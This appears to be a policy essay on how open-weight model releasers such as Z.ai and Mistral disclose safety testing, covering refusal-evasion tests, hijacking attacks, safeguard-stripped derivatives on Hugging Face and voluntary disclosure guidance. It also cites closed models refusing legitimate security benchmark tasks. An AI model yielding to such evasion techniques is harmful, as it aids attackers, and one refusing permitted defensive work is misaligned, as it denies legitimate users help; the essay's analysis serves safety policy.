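CAISI completed its assessment 22 days after the release. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results don't reflect any protections that Z.ai adds to its hosted service. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known ways to evade refusals. It never refused any of the 10 tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models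 CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. The publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it.

The Next Web, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, writes that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

The findings that GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests in one test and most of them in another can both be true, because the tests used different tasks. CAISI's exploit tasks were dual-use, meaning that a defender or legitimate researcher might also set them. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards respond to openly malicious wording but do not fully prevent help with an attack when the wording is neutral. SaferAI's finding of no refusals therefore applies to its own set of tasks and does not establish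 a general refusal rate of zero. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades nine developers partly on responses to direct harmful requests, places Z.ai fourth, ahead of Google and Meta.

A filter that looks for malicious wording would catch mainly the requests GLM-5.2 already refuses, so a deployer would have to restrict what the model can do, for instance by denying it the tools to run code. That would also shut out people who use it to secure their own systems. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

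CAISI calls its results a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because it used only prompts and did not test a version with the model's own safeguards removed. Its assessment therefore addresses whether the safeguards can be removed but does not estimate the worst case. The missing estimate leaves a smaller gap for hacking than for biology. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for a browser component, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 never refused such tasks, so refusals can hardly have hidden much of its ability, though further training might add some.

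### Kimi K3 and the warning about GLM-5.3

Outsiders also supplied important evidence on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July, US and UK government institutes jointly tested it on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most severe outcome, whereas the strongest closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. This is decent evidence that K3 was well behind the frontier in this skill. The tests didn't cover other kinds of hacking, K3's abilities in biology, or how it responds to further training.

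On 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities and would give selected security partners access first. Two months earlier, Z.ai had reported no hacking results.

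Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and they argue that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors. Their argument is only partly convincing, because better safety tuning would have hindered unskilled attackers, but a skilled group could have removed it. For that group, Z.ai's decision to publish such a capable model mattered more than how well it refused harmful requests.

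### When the disclosure comes from outside

A company releasing a model can disclose a risk before anyone has the weights, and can change its release decision because of what it found. Z.ai disclosed a risk in GLM-5.3 before anyone had the weights, and at least postponed the release. Outside evaluators usually start when the weights are published. CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 within 22 days, which was quick, but a deployer could have built a product in that time, and someone who downloads the model may never come across a US government report on it.

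Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to be lenient, but they have their own interests. Anthropic benefits if customers distrust open-weight models, and CAISI is a US agency assessing a Chinese company. Because the weights are open, Z.ai or anyone else with enough computing power can repeat the tests, which offers some protection against bias. The independent findings on GLM-5.2 also agree reasonably well. CAISI found the model about as capable at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier.

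Inkling's four testers fall somewhere between the two. They are independent organisations, but Thinking Machines chose the areas they tested and summarised their findings in its post. Knowing that outsiders tested the model is somewhat useful to readers, but the post doesn't give the testers' numerical results.

An outsider's report should not count as disclosure by the releaser, so Z.ai deserves no credit for what CAISI published about GLM-5.2. If anything, the assessment counts against Z.ai, because it shows that a modest set of tests, which any company able to train such a model could run, would have revealed the missing refusals before release.

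### The premises of the marginal-risk argument

Thinking Machines argues that releasing Inkling adds no material risk because people can already download models with similar dangerous capabilities. This argument depends on several premises, each of which could be false on its own.

It requires a fair measurement of the existing models. OpenAI's comparison erred on the side of caution, because only its own model had the extra training. A developer makes the opposite error if it tests its own model less thoroughly than others have tested rival models. Readers need scores to judge either kind of comparison.

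The existing models must also be real substitutes for the people who would misuse the new one. Thinking Machines Lab recognises this and says it considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisation or handling of images and audio could make harm easier. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on data-centre processors, which limits the risk because few people can run Inkling privately. But they could rent the machines, and the smaller version needs less memory.

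The baseline of existing models also moves, as it did while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, before the gap narrowed to 4 to 7 months. Comparing a new release with existing models can show that it changed little, but not that the level those models have already reached is tolerable.

### Five small steps

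The last premise is that small additions stay small. Suppose the most dangerous open-weight model scores 40 on an invented danger scale, and developers release a new model only if it scores at most 5 points above the most dangerous one available. Five developers then release one model each.

| Release | Danger score | Rise over the last | "No more than 5 points" test | Fixed limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
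| First | 43 | 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Second | 46 | 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Third | 49 | 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | Passes | Fails |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | Passes | Fails |

Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though together they have added 15 points. A single developer that went straight from 40 to 55 would have failed the test by 10 points. Because no developer decided on the full 15-point increase, none had to justify it.

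A defender of the marginal test can reply that gradual steps are safer than a leap because society can adapt between them. Thinking Machines similarly writes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. The argument for gradual steps holds if they are slow enough. Fifty-nine days after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and many hospitals or small firms would struggle to replace vulnerable software in that time.

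A better reply is to apply a fixed absolute threshold alongside the marginal test. With a threshold of 50, the developer of the fourth model would have to withhold it or find a safer form of access. The third model would then remain the most dangerous one available, and the fifth, 6 points higher, would fail both tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers in 2025 whose policies already set such thresholds by defining capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The list did not include Z.ai, Moonshot AI or Thinking Machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release tiers, compatible with both tests, in which how open a model may be depends on the safety its developer has demonstrated.

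The threshold has its own weakness, since it binds only the developers who adopt it. Once one developer has released a model at 55, another that withholds a model at 52 gives up the benefits of release but prevents little harm. This is a reason for many developers to share thresholds and publish them, so that outsiders can see who has crossed one. Thinking Machines writes that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient" for release. It has not yet published what would be sufficient, but it promises a framework with conditions for stopping.

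Releases later in the year raised the same problem. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, the company Reflection rates its model's offensive hacking risk as "Limited" because the model's ability is consistent with that of comparable open-weight models. Reflection tests refusals with some care, separating clearly harmful requests from harmful requests with an innocent framing, a distinction that mattered greatly for GLM-5.2. But it also reports that Beam is better at hacking than every Western open model, which makes it an advance among those models, and that it trails only the leading open models, which makes its ability seem unremarkable. The leaders presumably include GLM-5.3, so Beam's risk looks limited partly by comparison with a model whose own developer delayed it because of its hacking risk.

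## Mistral 7B and other models released without safety tuning

Meta, Google and OpenAI trained their models to refuse harmful requests before publishing the weights. Mistral AI apparently skipped this step with Mistral 7B Instruct, which it released in September 2023. *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1* calls the model "a quick demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune. It also states that the fine-tuned model "does not have any moderation mechanisms." Mistral adds that it looks forward to working with the community on guardrails, so that people can use the model where its output needs moderation.

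This notice is more useful than a warning that a model may generate harmful content, because a deployer can infer that it has to supply every safeguard itself. Tests of the released model are also more informative than usual. Retraining can completely change a safety-tuned model's refusal rate, but Mistral 7B Instruct rarely refused harmful requests in the first place, so its behaviour on release was already close to what an attacker would get by removing its refusals.

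### A notice added after the release

404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reports that Mistral announced its first model by posting a BitTorrent link. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions and published some of the model's answers, which included instructions for violence and arguments for ethnic cleansing. According to 404 Media, Mistral added the notice to its release page only after Röttger published the answers, and to Hugging Face only after the initial release. The first people to download the model therefore had no warning, and Mistral could not send them one.

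Röttger objected mainly to Mistral's silence about the model's safety, which it had either not tested or tested without publishing the results. He thought a company that meant to share an unmoderated model should have said so from the start, especially since Mistral was presenting it as an alternative to Llama 2. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible, praised the release. Mistral had written at the launch that community-backed development was the surest way to fight "censorship and bias", and that open models would let public institutions audit AI systems for flaws.

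The model's answers were inconsistent. It explained how to attack a woman in the street, but refused to answer a question about beating one's wife and suggested a therapist. Mistral had fine-tuned it on public conversation datasets, some of which may well have contained refusals. A deployer who tried only a few questions could have concluded that the model was much safer than it was.

*Mistral 7B*, the paper that the card links to, proposes two safeguards. The first is an optional system prompt that makes the model more cautious. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, the paper reports 6.84 for the model without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with the one written for Llama 2. The second is to use the model as a filter that classifies requests and answers as acceptable or not. The card mentions neither, so a deployer who read only the card would learn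 that safeguards were missing but not that Mistral had proposed these two.

### Four kinds of model without safeguards

404 Media attributes the answers to Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model, but the notice Mistral added concerns the Instruct version. The two are easy to confuse, and people also use words such as "uncensored" for models whose safeguards are missing for different reasons.

| Kind of model | Example | What users were told |
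|---|---|---|
| Base model, not yet tuned to follow instructions | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | It is a base model and therefore has no moderation mechanisms |
| Instruction-following model released without safety tuning | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | It has no moderation mechanisms |
| Model that its developer tuned to comply with everything | OpenAI's test version of gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI described it in the gpt-oss card but did not release it |
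| Derivative whose safeguards someone removed | A modified GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face | It refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, by its creator's count |

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* says the model has no moderation mechanisms because it is a base model. That explanation is fair, since safety tuning normally comes later. It does not apply to the Instruct version, which Mistral had already trained to answer questions and could have trained to refuse some of them.

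For testing, developers build models tuned to comply with every request, but they seldom publish them. OpenAI built one that refused almost nothing. Mistral did something similar with Large 4, its largest open-weight model. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that security experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer restrictions before the public release. That version may still have refused some requests.

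*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes the GLM-5.3 derivative. The derivative's creator publishes a refusal rate, which Google did not do for Gemma 4. The figure is unverified, but deployers can tell from it that safety results for the original GLM-5.3 no longer apply.

The work left to a deployer depends on the kind of model. A base model needs further training before it can work as a chatbot, and the deployer can use that training to add refusals. An instruction-following model without safety tuning works immediately, so it is easier to put into a product without noticing that the tuning is missing. With a derivative, the deployer also has to find out who modified it and whether they changed anything else.

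### Mistral's documentation from Mixtral to Large 4

Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B*, the card for its next, larger model, repeats the notice almost word for word. Mistral also offered API customers an optional setting that added a safety prompt. The January 2024 entry in Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the documentation had given the setting the wrong name, and that the API had until then silently ignored settings it did not recognise. A customer who followed the old instructions could therefore have had no safety prompt and no error message. Any safeguard that the deployer has to switch on carries this risk.

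In November 2024, Mistral AI announced a filter that sorts text into nine categories and wrote that "system level guardrails are critical to protecting downstream deployments" (*Mistral Moderation API*, 2024). Mistral's changelog dates its next large model, Large 24.11, to the same month. Microsoft's catalogue page for that model, *Mistral Large 24.11*, states that the provider has not supplied information on safety techniques, safety evaluations, known limitations or acceptable use. Mistral may have published some of it elsewhere, but a customer choosing from Microsoft's catalogue would not have seen it.

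Mistral still treats moderation largely as the deployer's choice. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* says that safe output may be crucial in a chatbot and offers rules that developers can add to their API requests. Mistral also introduced Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier for text and images, in August 2026 (Mistral AI, 2026).

Mistral made a larger change with Large 4 by releasing it in stages. It made the model available through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, it held the weights back until it had completed security tests. Casper and colleagues had found no staged release in the documentation of any of the 16 models they examined a year earlier.

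news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which draws on the model card and Mistral's announcement, reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. Mistral calls this the highest rate measured among open models. It also concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. In three years the company has gone from stating that a model had no safeguards to publishing a refusal rate and naming a danger.

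The rate comes from Mistral's own tests and applies only to the unmodified weights. It may also depend heavily on wording, as it did for GLM-5.2. *Hannibal Mistral*, an independent test of Mistral's other recent models, found that their default refusals had improved but remained weak.

### The argument from removability

Someone defending the 2023 release could argue that a safeguard anyone can remove isn't worth shipping, and that leaving it out costs nothing as long as the releaser is candid. The argument needs all of these premises:

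1. Anyone who wants to remove the safeguard can do so cheaply.
2. The people it is meant to stop will go to that trouble.
3. It does no good for anyone else.
4. People who need a safeguard will learn that it is missing and add their own.

Refusals are easy to remove. Doing so used to take time and expertise, but new tools have made it possible with little skill, as WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports. Safeguards created by filtering training data can be harder to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing experiments that filtering out whole scientific fields can give a model fairly durable safeguards, whereas filtering aimed at simple behaviour such as toxicity does not. For a model without safety tuning, the choice of training data is the only safeguard in the weights. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company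 no points for disclosing its public datasets, because Mistral does not provide information about its training data.

A skilled group planning an attack will remove a model's safeguards or download a derivative without them, but someone acting on impulse may not. Suppose 10,000 people make a harmful request to a model on their own computers and it refuses. If nine in ten give up, the refusals have stopped 9,000 people, although all 10,000 could have removed the safeguards. The real share who give up could be much lower.

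WXXI News reports that someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another member recommended a tool. The model's refusals had evidently been an obstacle, but a single reply offered a way around them. Alan Woodward, a security expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from distributing the modified models on a mass scale. The original models' refusals deter people less as more ready-made modified versions become available.

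Refusals can help people who do not hold a model's weights, so the claim that they do no good for anyone else is the weakest premise. People with the weights can remove the refusals, but a customer talking to a shop's chatbot cannot retrain the model behind it, and neither can a teenager who asks a homework assistant about self-harm. Both get the model's default behavior unless the deployer changes it. Search engines have similar defaults. 404 Media found that Google's first result for a question about killing a wife was a domestic violence hotline, although the user could easily have searched for something else.

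Deployers also inherit these defaults and may not know what they are. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *mistralai Mistral 7B Instruct v01*, reproduces Mistral's notice in full. HubSpot, a business software company, gives the model's safety rating as "Good" on *Mistral 7b Instruct*, its page describing the model for customers. HubSpot may have added good filters around the model, but the page omits Mistral's disclosure that the model has no moderation, and a customer would not guess this from the rating.

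A company that hosts a model can add a default safeguard if the model lacks one. Microsoft's *Mistral Large (2407)* states that requests and answers pass through Microsoft's content filter unless the customer configures it differently. The filter protects products that run on Microsoft's service, but not those that run the same weights elsewhere.

The easier safety tuning is to remove, the less it inconveniences people who don't want it, so easy removal is a reason to include it. Adding it is harder, since a deployer needs examples, testers and some knowledge of how models fail. A developer choosing one default for both groups should normally pick the one that is easier to reverse. Mistral did the opposite in its early releases, which left the harder job of adding safety tuning to firms that might not have known they needed to do it.

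The argument from removability is stronger for severe risks such as help with biological weapons, because the people most likely to cause that harm are also most likely to remove the refusals. But releasing a model without safety tuning is still not harmless, even when the developer is candid about it. As with GLM-5.3, the decision to publish the weights matters more.

### The case for untuned releases

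Models without refusals have good uses. Researchers can compare them with tuned versions to study what safety tuning changes. WXXI News reports that law enforcement agencies may use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks, and that others use them in cybersecurity research. A researcher who uses a modified model has to trust a stranger's changes, whereas an untuned model from its original developer has a known history.

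Untuned models also refuse fewer harmless requests. The Mistral 7B paper reports that when both models had a safety prompt, Mistral's model correctly answered a question that Llama 2 declined. Llama 2 answered it correctly without the prompt.

Security work in 2026 provides stronger evidence. *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports results on three tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The two closed models tested declined some of the tasks.

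| Model | CyberGym-E2E | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 82% | 51% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 1% | 58% | 27% |

The closed models beat Large 4 on two tests and scored close to zero on the other, so that low score probably reflects refusals more than a lack of skill. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that safety filters in closed models can block this work.

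False refusals are a real drawback of safety tuning, but they don't justify leaving it out. Large 4 has safety tuning and, if Mistral's figure is right, refuses nearly all openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. It seems possible to reduce false refusals by targeting refusals better. But some attackers will present their requests as defensive work, and a model that freely helps defenders will help those attackers too.

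The remaining argument for releasing models without safety tuning is that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told NPR, in an article republished by WXXI News, that a very small set of companies now makes that decision, and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would lock in their power. People who disagree with a company's idea of harm do benefit from being able to change how its model behaves. A releaser can give them much of that choice by publishing the base model beside a safety-tuned one, as Google does with Gemma 4. Mistral demonstrated in 2023 that its base model was easy to turn into a working chatbot.

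### Labels and hosting

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. In May, WXXI News had reported over 6,000 with one of these labels, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two 2026 counts are not evidence of growth between May and July, because Stokel-Walker included more labels. Both counts depend on creators labelling their models honestly, and may include several versions of the same modification. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the number derived from gpt-oss alone in the hundreds in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

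The Insider's *FT*, relaying Financial Times reporting, cites a tool developer's claim that people had used his program to make over 3,500 such models, with more than 13 million downloads in total. That average of about 3,700 downloads per model gives some idea of demand, but one person can download many models, and download counts don't show how people used them. The evidence of misuse is still anecdotal, partly because the models run on private machines.

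Hugging Face's content policy, as Stokel-Walker describes it, forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear how this applies to a model that someone has only modified to stop it refusing requests. In early October the platform took down a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other modified models by the same creator stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that requires users to accept conditions before they can access the files. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others up.

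If one model was removed because of its explicit name while the other remained, creators have a reason to describe their models less openly. The two models may have been equally dangerous.

A label such as "uncensored" can warn off a company choosing a model for a children's app, but it can also help someone who wants to commit fraud find the model. A precise figure, such as a 7.5% refusal rate, can have the same two effects. The wording around the label is a better clue to its purpose. A creator who mainly wants to warn people would say which uses the model is unsuitable for and what safeguards a deployer should add. Several of the creators Stokel-Walker describes promote their models as useful for attacks.

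Mistral's 2023 notice falls between the two. It implicitly warns that the model was not ready for settings that need moderation, but it gives no test results, and the card offers no remedy. Some admirers of the release saw the lack of restrictions as its main attraction.

Banning the labels would probably make matters worse. Creators could keep the same weights online under a neutral name, and a deployer would have to test the model to discover that its refusals were gone. Hugging Face could instead require the label on each model's page and leave labelled models out of its search results and rankings. Researchers would have more trouble finding them, but a deployer who reached the page by another route would still see the warning.

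## Voluntary guidance on what to disclose

Each releaser discussed so far decided for itself what to write about its safeguards. Since 2023, several organisations have published voluntary advice on what releasers should document. The main texts come from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and from three government bodies: NTIA and NIST in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. Chae and colleagues add a template called a safety card for releasers to fill in.

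### Partnership on AI and the open-model value chain

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) sets out 22 guidelines for organisations that train general-purpose models. Before development starts, the organisation should disclose its planned tests and risk management. At release, it should report publicly on its tests and on the model's limitations and potential risks, and give developers the documentation they need to build on the model safely. After release, it should report safety incidents and retire models according to clear criteria. How many guidelines apply depends on the model's capability and how it is released.

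Khan's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024) reports that public comments on this version stressed the responsibility of organisations other than the original developer. Partnership on AI's web page for this work, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, lists a July 2024 report on reducing risk along the open-model value chain, which runs from suppliers of data and computing power to the people who use a finished product. In November, Partnership on AI published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), a checklist for open releases that assigns 15 measures to particular links in the chain. For example, the releaser writes guidance for deployers, developers of derivative models share that work, and hosting platforms can make the guidance easier to find.

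According to the checklist, this guidance can cover intended uses, limitations, steps against misuse and safe ways to build on the model. Partnership on AI also suggests that releasers fine-tune their model before publishing it, to bring out undesirable behaviour. It does not say that the documentation should include the results, so a releaser could keep them private and still follow the checklist, although the 2023 guideline on public reporting would arguably cover them.

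Most of the measures are phrased as things that releasers "can" or "could" do, so it is hard to tell when a releaser has fallen short. The newest item on the project's page dates from November 2024. A separate Partnership on AI report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, lists four practices that working groups identified for recording a model's effects after release.

### What government bodies ask for

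NTIA wrote its 2024 report for policymakers deciding how to treat open weights. In the background chapter, it describes model cards, and data sheets on how developers collected their training data, as ways to be more transparent, but doesn't ask releasers to include anything in particular. It also notes there that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that a release was dangerous may emerge only after it can't be reversed. The releaser is one of the few parties able to test the model earlier, which is a good reason to expect it to publish what it finds.

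NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, is much more specific. For each recommended practice, NIST lists records that would show whether and how a developer followed it. Four groups of records matter most for open weights:

- **Capability tests.** Developers should try to get the model's best performance on dangerous tasks, including by fine-tuning it. They should describe each test in enough detail for others to reproduce it.
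- **Attacks on the safeguards.** Testers should consider attackers who have the weights themselves. The developer records the testers' expertise, resources, time and access, and how far they succeeded.
- **Residual risk.** The developer records the risk it expects from each planned deployment, and its basis for judging that risk acceptable.
- **Public reports.** The developer publishes test methods and results, describes its safeguards, and lists steps that deployers should take. It updates the report regularly, for instance with each major version.

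The records of attacks on the safeguards would give a rough idea of the time, skill and money needed to remove them. If three testers removed a model's refusals in two days with $500 of computing power, similarly skilled attackers would need no more than that. A failed attempt would be less informative, because a better team might succeed. The record of why a developer judged the risk acceptable is close to what METR asked OpenAI to provide for gpt-oss.

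However, NIST allows developers to keep many of these records internal or share them only with selected parties. The guidelines are also narrow in scope. They cover models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes Mistral 7B. They address deliberate misuse that threatens public safety, so they don't cover a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals. They also apply to marginal risk, so a company that releases a model it considers unremarkable has a reason to document little.

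NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) says the second draft of the guidelines followed comments from more than 70 experts and includes changes for developers of open models. The guidelines apparently remain a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no step after the consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still called them a draft in an update dated March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also been testing individual open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

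The UK AI Security Institute's guidance is clearest about testing modified models, calling worst-case tests after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open releases. It briefly notes that detailed documentation helps researchers understand a system and its effects, and offers an example checklist for summarising how a releaser managed the risks of a release. The guidance is a blog post rather than a formal standard, and its ratings of different safeguards are the institute's researchers' best guesses.

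### The safety card, section by section

The template by Chae and colleagues has nine sections, numbered from 0. Section 0 states that the card is meant to inform readers and is neither a guarantee of safe use nor a substitute for their own checks. In section 1, the releaser identifies the model, its size, the tools it can use, and its intended and discouraged uses. The releaser also ticks the assumptions it has made about deployment, for example that users will fine-tune the model.

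Section 2 covers where the model's behaviour came from, which Chae and colleagues call its heritage. The releaser names the base model and any other model that generated training examples, judged answers or served as a pattern to imitate. The releaser also says whether those models influenced its refusals and, if possible, what share of the training data came from other models. Section 3 covers safety tuning, including how much of the feedback came from people and how much from another AI model, and who tried to break the safeguards.

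In Section 4, on safety tests, the releaser describes how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded ones, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and attempts to evade refusals. The releaser also gives the number of test requests, the date, and whether people or a model judged the answers. GLM-5.2's deployers could have learned from the entry for reworded requests that the model's refusals depended heavily on wording. Other entries are less useful. For example, a health service can't tell from a ticked box for "avoids medical diagnosis without disclaimers" how often the model gives a diagnosis without one.

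Part of section 4 covers open weights. The releaser ticks a box if testing confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards, and gives the amount of further training that weakens them, if known. A releaser that tested ways to bypass the safeguards also reports the effort required and the most effective method. A cost statement needs the effort, but a releaser could reasonably leave the method blank, since publishing it could help an attacker and would rarely help a deployer.

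Section 5, for benchmark scores, is optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origin more important. That seems the wrong priority for deployers, who need failure rates to choose between models. Section 6 lists known failures and gaps in testing, with a box for safety behaviour that nobody has tested systematically across languages. That box would have been useful to the firm planning a Swahili chatbot.

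Section 7 sets rules for derivatives. The safety results apply only to the exact version tested, and anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. Developers of derivatives may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word, and should at least spot-check important safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. Because a template cannot enforce these rules, Chae and colleagues also propose a revised Apache licence in which the model card replaces the copyright notice that redistributors must now pass on.

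Section 8 links the card to the licence and acceptable use policy, and the releaser is asked to explain any contradictions between them. The section also has fields for the last update, the next scheduled review, a contact for safety concerns, and a process for reporting weaknesses responsibly.

The template has no field for what the model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. Even a fully completed card could therefore reach the third rung of the ladder, the cost of removing the safeguards, without describing those capabilities.

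### The requests side by side

| Requested item | Partnership on AI | NTIA, background chapter | NIST, AI 800-1 | UK AI Security Institute, post | Chae and colleagues, safety card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Limitations and potential risks | Mentions model cards, no request | Results and limits of misuse tests | "Detailed documentation", contents unspecified | Known failures and untested areas |
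| Tests after tampering | Suggests tests, does not specify publication | No request | Tests with fine-tuning and access to the weights | Calls the tests crucial, does not specify publication | Whether testing confirmed a bypass, with details |
| Cost of removal | No request | No request | Indirectly, through testers' time and resources | No request | Effort required, if tested |
| Advice to deployers | Yes | No request | Yes, on misuse | No request | Yes |
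| Updates after release | Continuous updates to guidance | No request | Regular reports | No request | Last update and next review |
| Incident contact | Yes | No request | Yes, with a policy on reporting flaws | No request | Yes |

The guidance differs partly because it was written for different purposes. NIST is concerned with attacks on public safety, so it asks for evidence about what an attacker could do. Chae and colleagues start from a model's Hugging Face page and focus on what a deployer needs to know about the model. Partnership on AI wrote for many kinds of organisation, which may explain its permissive wording. There is also no agreed way to measure tamper resistance, so guidance cannot yet specify exactly which figure to report.

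Because of these differences, a releaser can choose the guidance it already satisfies. Partnership on AI cites Meta's Llama Guard as an example of good support for deployers, and Meta's guides provide much of the advice the checklist describes. But the same documentation would fall well short of what NIST requests, because it contains no results from tests of a modified model.

Even the more demanding guidance is weak on updates. NIST gives the example of publishing a new report with each major version, but that would not cover the old open-weight versions that people keep using. A scheduled review of the old model's card would suit open weights better, provided the releaser repeats the tests.

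### The cost to a small releaser

Suppose two people fine-tune an open-weight model to summarise contracts and want to publish it with a safety card. They might spend 16 hours on the sections about origin, uses and training. For the tests, they write 100 harmful requests for each of the template's five scenarios. Judging the 500 answers at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. Trying to remove the safeguards from a copy might take a working day, and retesting that copy another 17 hours. The total is about 58 hours, or a week and a half of one person's work, plus a modest computing bill.

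The pair can manage that once. If they publish a new version every month and repeat only the basic tests, they spend another 200 hours a year. The spot checks that Chae and colleagues accept as a minimum would reduce that time considerably.

The pair could not carry out a full assessment under AI 800-1. NIST acknowledges that judging some risks, such as help with biological weapons, takes scarce expertise, and it expects smaller developers to apply the practices differently. The pair could instead cite the original releaser's worst-case estimate, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-safeguard, if their own training added nothing dangerous. But if a large company doesn't test its model and publish an estimate, no small developer building on that model can cite one.

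Chae and colleagues recognise that disclosure rules can burden developers, reduce competition and crowd out more useful information. They reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. Many are, but that doesn't reduce the work for a small developer who has to write the card. A shorter card would keep most of the value for deployers if it included the tests of harmful requests, the effort needed to remove the safeguards, the untested areas and a contact.

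### When releasers ignore the guidance

Developers face no penalty for ignoring any of these texts. By October 2025, both Partnership on AI and NIST had recommended tests that involve fine-tuning, yet only OpenAI, of the ten language-model developers in the audit by Casper and colleagues, had reported tampering tests. It is unclear whether the guidance influenced OpenAI.

Voluntary disclosure can also put a candid releaser at a disadvantage. A customer who sees Meta's failure rate for Muse Glimmer beside Google's word "minimal" for Gemma 4 may conclude that Glimmer is less safe. This disadvantage would largely disappear if all releasers reported results from the same test, but no single releaser can make that happen.

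Laws do little to fill the gap in disclosure. The EU AI Act exempts many open-source models from its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, and California's frontier AI law requires only very large developers to publish risk protocols.

Hosting platforms have more practical influence, since most people who release models want them listed there. Partnership on AI suggests that a platform could check a model's documentation before accepting an upload. It also cautions that developers often publish many quick revisions, and that a platform that approves documents may start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral host. A lighter option would be to display the safety card's fields on every model's page and show which ones are empty. Deployers would then see "effort to remove safeguards: not reported" without the platform judging anyone's answer.

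### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter to US policymakers. It had 25 signatories that day, according to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Axios, 2026).

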